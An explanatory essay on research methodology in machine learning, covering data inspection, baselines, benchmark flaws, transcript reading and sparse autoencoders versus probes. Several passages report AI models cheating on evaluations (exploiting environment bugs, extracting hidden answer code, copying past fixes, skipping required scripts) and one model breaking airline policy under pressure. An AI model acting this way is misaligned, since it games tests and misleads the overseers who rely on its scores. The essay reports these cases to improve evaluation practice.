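# Senior machine learning researchers' advice on research judgment: what it says, where it conflicts and how well it holds up

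## What advice do senior machine learning researchers keep giving?

Research judgment is the ability to choose problems, design experiments and interpret results well, without yet knowing how the research will turn out. In machine learning, where programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, many researchers call it "research taste". Over the past decade, several prominent researchers have written about how they exercise it, and newcomers now study their advice. Most of the advice consists of rules of thumb that usually help but aren't guaranteed to work.

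Researchers differ on how much the word "taste" covers. Wei's *Practicing AI research* uses it for the choice of a topic, and Schulman's *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (2020) similarly refers to taste in problems. *Research Taste*, a short entry by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson on the web forum LessWrong, defines it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, uses the word more broadly. In the third post of his 2025 series, *My Research Process*, he includes every decision without an obvious right answer, such as which odd result to pursue, which experiment would distinguish between two explanations, and which finding the paper should focus on. The broader definition fits the advice better, since much of it concerns what to do after choosing a topic.

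Nanda also divides this ability into four parts. The first is gut feeling, built up through many past projects. The second is explicit knowledge of the domain, which lets a researcher back up the gut feeling or overrule it. The other two are a picture of what matters in the field and enough conviction to get through setbacks. He warns that people generally acquire the conviction long before their intuitions are correct.

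### The basic terms, on one small example

Suppose a company wants a text classifier, a program that in this case marks each customer message as a complaint or not. Staff have labelled 10,000 old messages by hand, 3,000 of them as complaints. The classifier is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers step by step until the function's outputs match the labels.

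The company splits the 10,000 messages into 8,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. A network can fit its training examples so closely that its score on them reveals little about how it will handle new messages. The test data play no part in training, so they can stand in for new messages. Developers use the validation data to compare versions during development, so that the test data remain unused until the end.

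A metric is a number used to rank methods or models. The obvious one here is accuracy, the share of messages that the classifier labels correctly. But a program that always answers "not a complaint" scores 70% and catches no complaints, so a company that cares about unhappy customers may prefer to measure the share of complaints caught. That program is still useful as a baseline, a simple or existing method whose score a new method must beat. Another baseline might flag any message that contains "refund" or "broken". If that rule reaches 80% accuracy, a neural network at 82% adds very little.

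Training minimizes the loss, which, unlike accuracy, also depends on how confident the network was. A common choice of loss for a single message is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the correct label. A classifier that gives 50% to each of two labels has a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez (2024) recommends checking that the loss on test data falls below this chance level, and also looking at accuracy, because the average loss can rise even while the network gets more answers right. A few confident mistakes can cause this, since a message on which the network gave the correct label only 1% has a loss of 4.6.

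Hyperparameters are settings that the researcher chooses and training does not change. The learning rate controls how much each adjustment changes the network's numbers, the batch size is how many messages go into one adjustment, and the number of epochs is how many times training passes through the data. Perez says these three settings are typically the most important in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning takes a network already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on a smaller, specific set, here the 8,000 messages.

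Chance also affects a classifier's accuracy. A random number generator typically sets the order of the messages and the starting values of any new parts of the network, and a number called the random seed determines what the generator produces. The same code with the same seed should give the same classifier, while three different seeds might give accuracies of 89.8%, 90.3% and 91.1%. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), Andrej Karpathy, a researcher known for his work on neural networks for images, advises using a fixed seed during development so that a change in the score comes from a change in the code.

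A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The company would create a small benchmark if it published its test messages, named accuracy as the score and invited other teams to report their results.

### Why judgment matters so much in this field

Machine learning experiments are often quick to run. Perez points out that a single message to a chatbot can serve as a first test of an idea about language models, and he suggests sending 10 to 100 before building anything. He wants collaborators to bring more results to a weekly meeting than they can discuss in an hour.

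Even when runs are short, researchers have to choose which settings to leave out, because trying every combination takes too long. If the complaint classifier has five hyperparameters with four possible values each, there are 1,024 combinations. Running each with three seeds makes 3,072 runs, and at ten minutes a run, testing that one idea would take one machine about 21 days.

The results are also noisy. An accuracy of 90% measured on 1,000 messages has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points, so another sample of 1,000 messages could easily have given 89% or 91%. The random seed adds more variation. When a new version scores one point higher, the researcher has to judge whether to believe the improvement, do more runs or move on.

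Failures are just as hard to interpret, because broken code often still runs and produces a somewhat worse network. A disappointing score may reflect a bad idea or only a bad implementation. Schulman describes the same difficulty in deciding whether to quit, because some ideas show no promise only because one detail is wrong, while others will fail however long anyone works on them.

Researchers learn more slowly from choosing projects than from designing experiments. Nanda observes that an experiment can produce a result within hours or days, but it can take months to find out whether the project was a good idea. A researcher might design hundreds of experiments in the time it takes to choose a handful of projects, and so gets far less practice at choosing. This is his main reason for leaning on a mentor, whose answers supply some of the missing experience. It is also a reason to read what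 senior researchers have written.

### Who wrote the advice, and for whom

The oldest of the main texts, *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 1986), is a talk about science in general. The mathematician Richard Hamming, who had spent thirty years at Bell Labs, gave it on 7 March 1986 to about 200 staff and visitors at Bell Communications Research. He set out to explain why so few scientists make significant contributions and so many are forgotten. His standard was work of Nobel Prize quality. He urged his listeners to work on important problems, but he counted a problem as important only if somebody had a reasonable way to attack it, which ruled out time travel and antigravity.

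John Schulman applied the theme to machine learning. He wrote his guide in December 2017 for participants in the OpenAI Fellows programme, run by the AI company where he then worked, and published it on 24 January 2020. It covers how to choose problems, make steady progress on them and keep learning. Much of it draws on his doctoral years, when he developed widely used training algorithms while trying to get a simulated humanoid robot to learn to run.

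Jason Wei's undated essay has a similar range but a more modest tone. Wei says he is not particularly experienced, despite the word "Senior" in his job title, and refers readers to Hamming, Schulman and Karpathy for better advice than his own. He describes research as a skill that people learn by practice, like sport or music, and divides it into choosing ideas, running experiments, writing papers and getting the work noticed.

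Other researchers give advice on day-to-day work. Jacob Steinhardt's essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018) treats a project as a set of uncertain steps and explains how to choose which to take first. Perez quotes its central principle, "reduce uncertainty at the fastest possible rate". Karpathy wrote his recipe for people who can explain how a neural network works but still cannot train a good one. It grew out of a tweet about common mistakes and sets out a fixed order of work, from inspecting the data to making the final gains in accuracy. It starts after the researcher has chosen a problem.

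Perez, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, addressed the people he supervises, many of them on their first project. Their field is alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and his tips cover its experimental side with large language models. He even puts rough weights on what he looks for in a collaborator:

| What Perez looks for | Weight |
|---|---|
| Getting ideas to work quickly | 70% |
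| Driving the direction of the project | 20% |
| Communicating ideas clearly | 5% |
| Other, such as being a good teammate | 5% |

He emphasizes execution more for junior collaborators, since he often sets the direction himself. Hamming was talking to scientists who had at least some say over what they worked on. This difference in audience explains some of the apparent disagreement between the two.

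Nanda's series is the most recent. It began on 26 April 2025 with *How I Think About My Research Process*, and it follows a project from choosing a problem, through open-ended exploration and testing hypotheses, to the write-up. He draws his examples from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally. Experiments in that field tend to be quick, so his advice may apply less well in fields where a single run takes weeks.

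### Five common rules and three disputes

Five rules come up again and again, although the authors do not all stress the same ones.

1. Read the raw data, meaning individual examples and individual model outputs, before trusting a summary number.
2. Start with the simplest baseline and get it scored before building anything elaborate.
3. Test the riskiest assumption first, so that a doomed project fails before it has used up much time.
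4. Iterate fast, by shortening the time between having an idea and seeing a result.
5. Distrust surprising results until you have looked for a bug or a dull explanation.

Karpathy's recipe starts with the data, then moves on to baselines. He spends hours scanning thousands of examples before working on any network code. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei says that he enjoys reading data more than the average researcher, and that he once spent several days going through a dataset and giving each human annotator personal feedback.

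Steinhardt writes about the riskiest assumption. Nanda also addresses it in the second post of his *My Research Process* series, where he suggests asking early what the fastest way is to find out if a direction is doomed. Perez gives the most specific advice on speed. He wants frequently repeated experiments to take no more than about 16 hours, so that a run started in the evening finishes by the next morning or soon after. Nanda gives the most severe warning about too little scepticism. He estimates that it makes at least half of all papers basically useless, though this is his impression and he offers no count.

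The researchers disagree about where a project should come from. Schulman separates goal-driven research, where someone picks an outcome and solves whatever problems stand in the way, from idea-driven research, where someone reads a published paper and sees a way to improve on it. With the complaint classifier, a goal might be to catch complaints in a language for which nobody has labelled any messages, while an idea might be a small change to a training method that the researcher read about last week. Schulman recommends goal-driven research for most people. Wei passes on a friend's suggestion to choose a popular topic and do it better than everyone else, or to choose one that might become popular next.

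They also disagree about reading. Schulman recommends reading a lot, including textbooks and doctoral theses as well as papers, and tells beginners to reimplement algorithms from papers and compare their scores with the published ones. Perez considers reading papers "generally not very important" compared with running experiments, except at the start of a project or when the work is very close to one's own. Hamming advised reading to find out what the problems are, and thinking a problem through before looking at anyone's solution.

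The remaining dispute is over when to write. Starting a draft early can show which experiments are missing while there is time to run them, but the author may become attached to a story that the results later contradict. Perez keeps a running document of results from the start and writes the paper at the end. He allows two to four weeks or more for writing, partly because drafting tends to reveal further experiments that the argument needs. Hamming addressed how much time to spend on presentation, which he said must be at least half.

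MAIA, the AI alignment group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, teaches this advice to newcomers to AI safety in part of the last week of its current course. The stated aims of MAIA's *Research & Careers in Safety* include describing a project in terms of Nanda's stages of exploration, hypothesis-testing and distillation, and learning to choose experiments for the information they yield. The recommended readings include Schulman's guide and Steinhardt's essay, along with other pieces by Perez and Nanda. LASR Labs, a training programme for safety researchers, linked to Perez's tips in its calls for applicants for the summers of 2025 and 2026. One of the researchers Perez was mentoring used GPT-4 to turn the whole post into flashcards.

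## Why read the raw data and the model's outputs?

A researcher can learn from an average score how often a model was right, but not where it went wrong or why. Suppose the complaint classifier scores 90% on its 1,000 test messages. If all 100 mistakes are missed complaints, the company overlooks a third of its 300 unhappy customers. If they are all false alarms, it catches every complaint and staff waste a little time. Some labels may also be wrong. Someone who reads the 100 messages might find that the classifier was right about 40 of them, which would put its real accuracy closer to 94%, provided the other 900 labels are sound. Reading 100 short messages takes perhaps an hour, and the researcher can use the findings to decide whether to collect more complaints, flag fewer messages or fix the labels.

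### Before any training

In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, Karpathy looks for duplicates, corrupted images and labels, imbalances and biases. All of these could distort the complaint classifier's score. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 test messages are copies of training messages, and the network gets them right because it has memorized them. If it scores 90% overall, it got only 700 of the 800 new messages right, or 87.5%. This is data leakage, where information from the test reaches the model or its designer beforehand and inflates the score. The data would be imbalanced if only 40 of the training messages were about billing, and the network could learn little about them with hardly any effect on its average score. The data would be biased if most complaints came through a web form that adds the same footer, because the network could learn to spot the footer and then miss complaints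 sent by email.

Karpathy also watches how he classifies the examples, because this gives him an idea of what kind of network he will need. With images, he asks whether small local details are enough or the whole picture matters, and how far he could shrink the image without losing anything important. For the complaint messages, the equivalent question is whether single words are enough to classify most of them. "I don't need a refund, thanks" suggests that they aren't always enough, so a program that only counts words would make some mistakes.

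After reading the examples, he writes simple code to sort and filter them, for instance by type of label, and looks at the outliers. He finds that outliers almost always reveal bugs in the data or its preparation. He also inspects the data as it enters the network, since the preparation may have damaged it. Once the network makes predictions, he compares its mistakes with what he remembers of the data.

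### When the test is wrong

Standard test sets contain wrong labels, though researchers often treat the labels as correct. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked ten widely used image, text and audio test sets. They used trained classifiers to flag examples whose given label looked unlikely, then showed flagged examples to five paid online workers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, which put the error rate across the ten sets at 3.3% or more. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, 2,916 of the 50,000 validation images (nearly 6%) had wrong labels.

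Correcting the errors did not change how the networks ranked, but the larger networks had reproduced the label errors more than the smaller ones. On corrected ImageNet labels, the small network ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the prevalence of mislabelled images rose by just 6%. Trusting the labels may therefore do little harm if a researcher only needs a ranking on a fairly clean test set, but with noisier data it could lead them to choose the wrong network.

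Coding benchmarks use automated tests in place of labels. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from public Python projects, which engineers selected by screening 1,699 problems, with three reviewers for each. The model gets a bug report and the code from before the fix, and its change must pass tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later review of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of the 138. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another, the description covers one bug, but the tests check fixes for three.

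The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that its model often failed. It represents about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. Still, a model that failed those 82 and solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Some models also had information that the problem descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning used the software's release notes to identify a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description did not mention.

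OpenAI told developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Frontier models had gone from passing 23.3% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to passing 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, and experienced engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. If so, a model that scores 80% must have passed some of the broken tasks, which can happen when a test checks too little and accepts an incomplete fix. Models can also pass by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some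 models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Flawed tasks can also make a model look less capable than it is. τ-bench Airline tests AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, on airline customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and changes bookings in a database. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that 13 models completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They started with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so they were less likely to notice errors that let an agent pass undeservedly.

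Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but the same records showed that GPT-4 Turbo broke the airline's policy roughly four times as often on tasks where the customer pressed for an exception.

Sometimes reading shows that no single score will do. METR (2026), an organization that tests advanced AI models, ran into this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. By cheating it means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, for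 example, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depends on what to do with such runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Counting the runs as failures may underrate a model that could have solved the tasks properly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Someone who checked only which runs had passed would have estimated more than 270 hours.

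### How many transcripts are enough?

A transcript is the full record of what a model wrote and did during a task. Reading a few transcripts is enough to find common faults, but finding rare ones takes many more. If a fault affects one run in five, ten random transcripts have an 89% chance of including at least one case.

If someone reads 50 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no cheating, the true rate of cheating could still be just under 6%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that all 50 are clean is (1 − *p*)^50. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 6%, and lower when *p* is higher. For *n* transcripts, setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Lowering the upper bound to 1% takes 300 clean transcripts.

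The rule assumes that the reader notices every case. A reader who catches only a share *s* of them can claim no better than 3/(*ns*):

| Clean transcripts | Reader catches every case | Catches 80% | Catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 7.5% | 12% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.3% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) got matching numbers when they planned the study in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. To rule out a rate of 5% or more, a human reader who catches 80% of cases would have to find none in about 75 transcripts, and an automated reader that catches half would have to find none in about 120.

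The transcripts also have to be independent of one another. Thirty runs on each of ten tasks make 300 transcripts, but if the fault depends on the task, they may provide little more information than ten independent transcripts would.

The sample also has to be random, because researchers remember the vivid transcripts and easily cherry-pick them without meaning to. Nanda therefore advises choosing case studies at random, or showing several if there are only a few to choose from. He makes an exception for claims that something exists, where one example is enough.

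It also helps to search selectively. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the model may have found a shortcut, and at runs that hit a tool error or a length limit. This is likely to find faults faster than random reading, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are. And if a model recognizes that it is being tested, no amount of reading can show how it behaves outside the test.

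A developer who reads the test examples may start designing for them. Suppose a developer reads the 100 test messages that the complaint classifier got wrong and writes special rules that fix 30 of them. The score rises to 93%, but the classifier may be no better on new messages. This is another case of data leakage, because the developer has used the test data to design the classifier. It is safer to read only the training and validation data until the design is final.

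### Letting models do the reading

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez recommends looking at raw samples, but he says this becomes hard when there are many to compare. He suggests finding an automatic proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the reader is looking for. A crude proxy can miss most of the cases. Dubois and colleagues investigated unexpectedly low scores on a set of hacking challenges and found by hand that some agents had refused key steps as too dangerous. They then searched all the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but found only a few cases because the models had refused in many different ways.

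Reading everything by hand is often impossible. Mohl and colleagues note that a single evaluation task can involve 100 million to 1 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. One person reading 250 words a minute would need 5,000 hours to read 100 million tokens, assuming three-quarters of a word per token.

So researchers now use models to read transcripts for them. Mohl and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for four kinds of flaw in agent benchmarks, and compared the results with human grades on transcripts they had kept out of development:

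| Flaw | GPT-5.4: flawed transcripts flagged | GPT-5.4: sound transcripts cleared | Sonnet 4.6: flawed transcripts flagged | Sonnet 4.6: sound transcripts cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can get at the answer | 70% | 84% | 42% | 95% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 97% | 45% | 89% |
| Agent can pass by guessing | 93% | 86% | 44% | 94% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 89% | 17% | 92% |

Most transcripts are sound, so clearing 89% of them still leaves many false alarms. The published scores imply that only about one in six of GPT-5.4's flags for broken tools was correct. The models often lacked context. CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce results from scientific papers, leaves some software uninstalled on purpose, and the models reported this as a fault. They also found real problems. In one CORE-Bench task, an agent was supposed to run three scripts and report the labels on the final plot,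 but it found the labels in the plotting code and never ran the scripts.

The human graders could see what the models had flagged, which may have made the agreement look better than it was. Some estimates are also very rough, such as the 17% for Sonnet 4.6, which has a 95% interval from 0 to 46%.

Other comparisons are just as mixed. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers agreed with the agents' categories in 74% of cases, but the engineers named tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in 4.1%. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compared one person's labels with those of the model GPT-OSS-120B on the same 56 steps of agent behaviour. Their agreement on broad categories was only 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the steps came from just eight transcripts.

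Using a model to read data can give better results when researchers test the model first. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared models with human coders before using them to label 17,930 conversation turns, which were too many to label by hand. One model failed on two rare labels that required judging whether an idea came from the person or the AI, so a stronger model that had passed was used for those. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a similar check, using human-labelled transcripts that weren't used to write the model's instructions.

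Even an imperfect reader can catch an error that would spoil a whole set of results. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), researchers used automated reading to examine an agent that came with τ-bench and found actual benchmark questions in the agent's prompt as worked examples. They had already finished evaluating the agent, and they removed it from their analysis.

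## How strong is the simplest baseline?

Even a score from a sound test means little without something to compare it with. A baseline gives the score to beat, and a ceiling is an estimate of the best achievable score. Researchers usually get a ceiling by giving part of the system information it wouldn't have in real use.

In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Steinhardt imagines a system with three parts that interact in complicated ways, one of them hard to build. He suggests starting with a prototype in which that part cheats, for instance by looking at the test set or using information that the finished system won't have. Suppose the company with the complaint classifier also wants to catch complaints in foreign-language voicemails. It needs software to transcribe, translate and classify them, and good translation looks like the most work. Staff could translate 500 voicemails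 by hand and run the classifier on the translations. Suppose that answering "not a complaint" every time would be right for 70% of them. If the classifier gets 71% right, even a perfect translator won't help, because the problem is in another part of the system. If it gets 90% right with the hand translations and 84% with an off-the-shelf translator, a better translator could add about six points.

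That ceiling depends on the other parts and would rise if the company improved its speech recognition. It also doesn't show that anyone can build a good enough translator. Steinhardt therefore warns against cheating on the part that causes most of a project's uncertainty. It may be better to build that part for real and cheat on everything else.

Nachum's *Baselines and Oracles* describes how skipping this test can waste time. Nachum was working on representation learning, where a program learns a useful way to encode its inputs. After promising early results, he spent two months trying to improve the encoding, but performance didn't change. He then wrote an ideal encoding by hand, using his knowledge of the task, and gave it to the model. The score was no better than his early results, so he had already solved that part of the problem and something else was limiting performance.

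He now recommends implementing a few baselines and a few ceilings (he calls them "oracles") at the start of a project, and checking that there is a gap between them. If a project is about learning from little data, but the baselines do badly even with unlimited data, the shortage of data isn't the main problem. The gap also makes later scores easier to interpret. With a baseline of 84% and a ceiling of 90%, a new method that reaches 87% has achieved half of the possible improvement.

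### Ignoring the input, and asking people

The simplest baseline ignores its input. In his recipe, Karpathy suggests training the network with every input set to zero, so that it can learn only how common each label is. If the network does no better with the real inputs, it isn't learning anything from them, and there is probably a bug. Researchers can use random rewards as a similar control when they train language models with reinforcement learning, though in 2025 they disputed what the resulting gains meant.

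What this baseline scores depends on the metric. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested ways of detecting whether a passage contains a given concept. In one version of the test half the passages contained it, and in another only about 1% did. Always answering "absent" would be 99% accurate in the second version, so they used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged passages that really contain the concept (precision, *P*) with the share of such passages that the program flags (recall, *R*):

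F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A program that ignores its input and always answers "present" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of passages that contain the concept. Its F1 is 0.67 when that share is half and 0.02 when it is 1%. An F1 of 0.6 would therefore be worse than this baseline when half the passages contain the concept, but a good result when only 1% do.

For a human baseline, Karpathy suggests labelling some examples yourself, or having people label the data twice and scoring one set of labels against the other. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) cites a similar check on CoLA, a collection of English sentences marked as grammatical or not. The combined judgement of native speakers disagreed with 13% of the labels. So a classifier that matches 87% of the labels does as well as those speakers, and one that matches 95% may have learned the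 labellers' quirks rather than more grammar. People are a weak baseline on some other tasks. For example, few readers could say which headlines a newspaper put on its front page, and a network might easily do better.

### Unequal tuning

Researchers usually know their own method better than the baseline and spend longer tuning it, which alone can give it a convincing lead.

Suppose two methods are equally good, and that their scores under randomly chosen settings follow the same normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best of *n* tries then has an expected score of μ + *m*ₙσ, where

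*m*ₙ = *n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*.

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that the other *n* − 1 tries all fall below *x*. For 5 tries *m* is about 1.16, and for 100 tries it is about 2.51. If two methods are equally good, a researcher who gives the new one 100 tries and the baseline 5 can expect the new one to finish about 1.35 standard deviations ahead. If accuracy varies across settings with a standard deviation of one point, the lead is about 1.35 points.

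Each of the 105 tries is equally likely to be the best, so the new method has a 100 in 105 chance of winning.

| Tries for the baseline, against 100 for the new method | Expected lead of the new method | Chance that it wins |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.35 σ | 95% |
| 10 | 0.97 σ | 91% |
| 20 | 0.64 σ | 83% |
| 50 | 0.26 σ | 67% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% |

Fresh test data only partly solves this. A lead that came from luck on the validation data will disappear, but one that came from better settings will remain, and the researcher will still be wrong to credit it to the method.

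WildML's *Replication Issues in AI research* cites Melis and colleagues (2018), who found that a well-tuned LSTM, a network design from the 1990s, could outperform more recent models at language modelling. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) found a similar problem in recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users. They examined 18 neural methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as suggesting what similar users had liked, often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

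Giving each method the same number of tries doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because someone still has to choose a sensible range of settings to try. A guide to training neural networks published by Google describes a "vast gulf" between the results that experts and less skilled practitioners get from superficially similar methods. A baseline may score badly simply because nobody on the project knows how to use it well.

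Even when a new method beats the baseline in a fair comparison, its lead may be too small to matter. Schulman advises that a method only slightly better than the baseline had "better be very simple", because otherwise nobody, including its inventor, will use it. He would accept two lines of code for a 10% improvement and perhaps ten for 50%, though he made up these numbers for illustration. The rule counts against the neural network for complaints, which leads the two-word search by only two points but needs thousands of labelled messages and someone to maintain it.

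### Sparse autoencoders against probes and prompts

Interpretability researchers had to face these questions in 2025, over a method in which many of them had invested years of work. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that converts this list into a much longer one, in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from it. For activations *h*, it computes

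*z* = σ(*Ah* + *a*) and *ĥ* = *Bz* + *b*,

where σ here is a function that sets small values to zero. Training adjusts *A*, *a*, *B* and *b* to keep *ĥ* close to *h* while also keeping most of *z* at zero. The entries of *z* are called latents. The training uses no labels, yet many latents seem to correspond to something a person would recognize. One of them responds to mentions of living rooms.

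Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's latents directly. They had mostly measured how well SAEs reconstructed the model's activations. In 2025 several teams instead tested whether SAEs helped with practical tasks, and compared them with much simpler tools.

One such tool is the linear probe. It computes *w·h* + *b* from the raw activations *h*, with *w* and *b* trained to separate labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. It was reasonable to expect SAEs to improve on this, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents has fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns, which should help when data are scarce or unusual.

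Kantamneni and colleagues tested the argument on 113 yes-or-no datasets, mainly with the model Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, and trained a probe on those. They compared this probe with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, trying ten settings for each method. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

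Picking the best of many SAE probes by its test score would have favoured SAEs, so they imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one with the best validation score. They then asked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the test score. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly.

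SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement on average in any of three harder conditions where they should have had an advantage. The researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples in one, made one class as rare as 5% in another and flipped up to half the labels in the third. On eight datasets where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, ordinary logistic regression generalized better overall. The living-room latent shows one reason. It detected the phrase in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

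A weak baseline nearly changed the conclusion of a study of SAE probes. The first SAE probes used only the last token of each text and beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the researchers let the SAE probes use every token but kept the baselines on the last token, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7%, or about five of the 60 datasets in this comparison, once they added a baseline that could also use every token. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they call their results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

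Wu and colleagues also tested steering, which means changing a model's activations so that the model writes about a chosen concept. They took 500 concepts from the automatic descriptions of SAE latents, so each concept was supposed to have a matching latent. To steer with a latent, they added a multiple of its direction to the activations. The prompting baseline only added a written instruction before the user's request. Another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the request and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response rated 0 on any of them scored 0 overall.

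| Method | Detecting the concept (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |

These are averages over two layers in each of two models. For steering, prompting scored more than five times as high as SAEs. For detection, much of the SAEs' low score came from relying on the latents' descriptions. Choosing the latent with labelled examples instead raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, which is about what a program gets by counting words. The linear probe's advantage in detection didn't carry over to steering, where it did worse than the SAEs.

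Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, focused on a task with obvious practical value, detecting when users ask a model for something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). They expected SAE probes to generalize better than linear probes to the new examples, but the linear probes scored an AUC of 0.999 on them. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents did fit it, but their performance fell more than that of the linear probes on the new examples. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

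A linear probe trained on *ĥ*, the SAE's reconstruction, scored up to 0.048 lower on the new examples than one trained on the original activations, so the reconstruction was missing some of the relevant information.

SAEs did help the team check its data. One of the best latents for telling the classes apart seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realized only the harmless examples contained questions. They fixed this before training the final probes, so the linear probes benefited too and the comparison somewhat understates the value of SAEs. But Kantamneni and colleagues found they could catch similar flaws by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and looking at the passages it responded to most.

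### The case for the defence

Sam Marks, who also works on interpretability, thinks the probing experiments were valuable but tested the wrong claim. He argues that even if an SAE split the activations perfectly into human concepts, a probe limited to a few of those concepts might not generalize much better than an ordinary one. He thinks a fairer test is to have a person look at the latents and remove those that shouldn't matter. In his own work, he used this method to try to stop a classifier of people's professions from relying on gender, without any labelled examples that separated the two. A simple baseline, deleting gendered words, later turned out to work well too, and Marks says this made him less confident that his method would succeed on harder cases.

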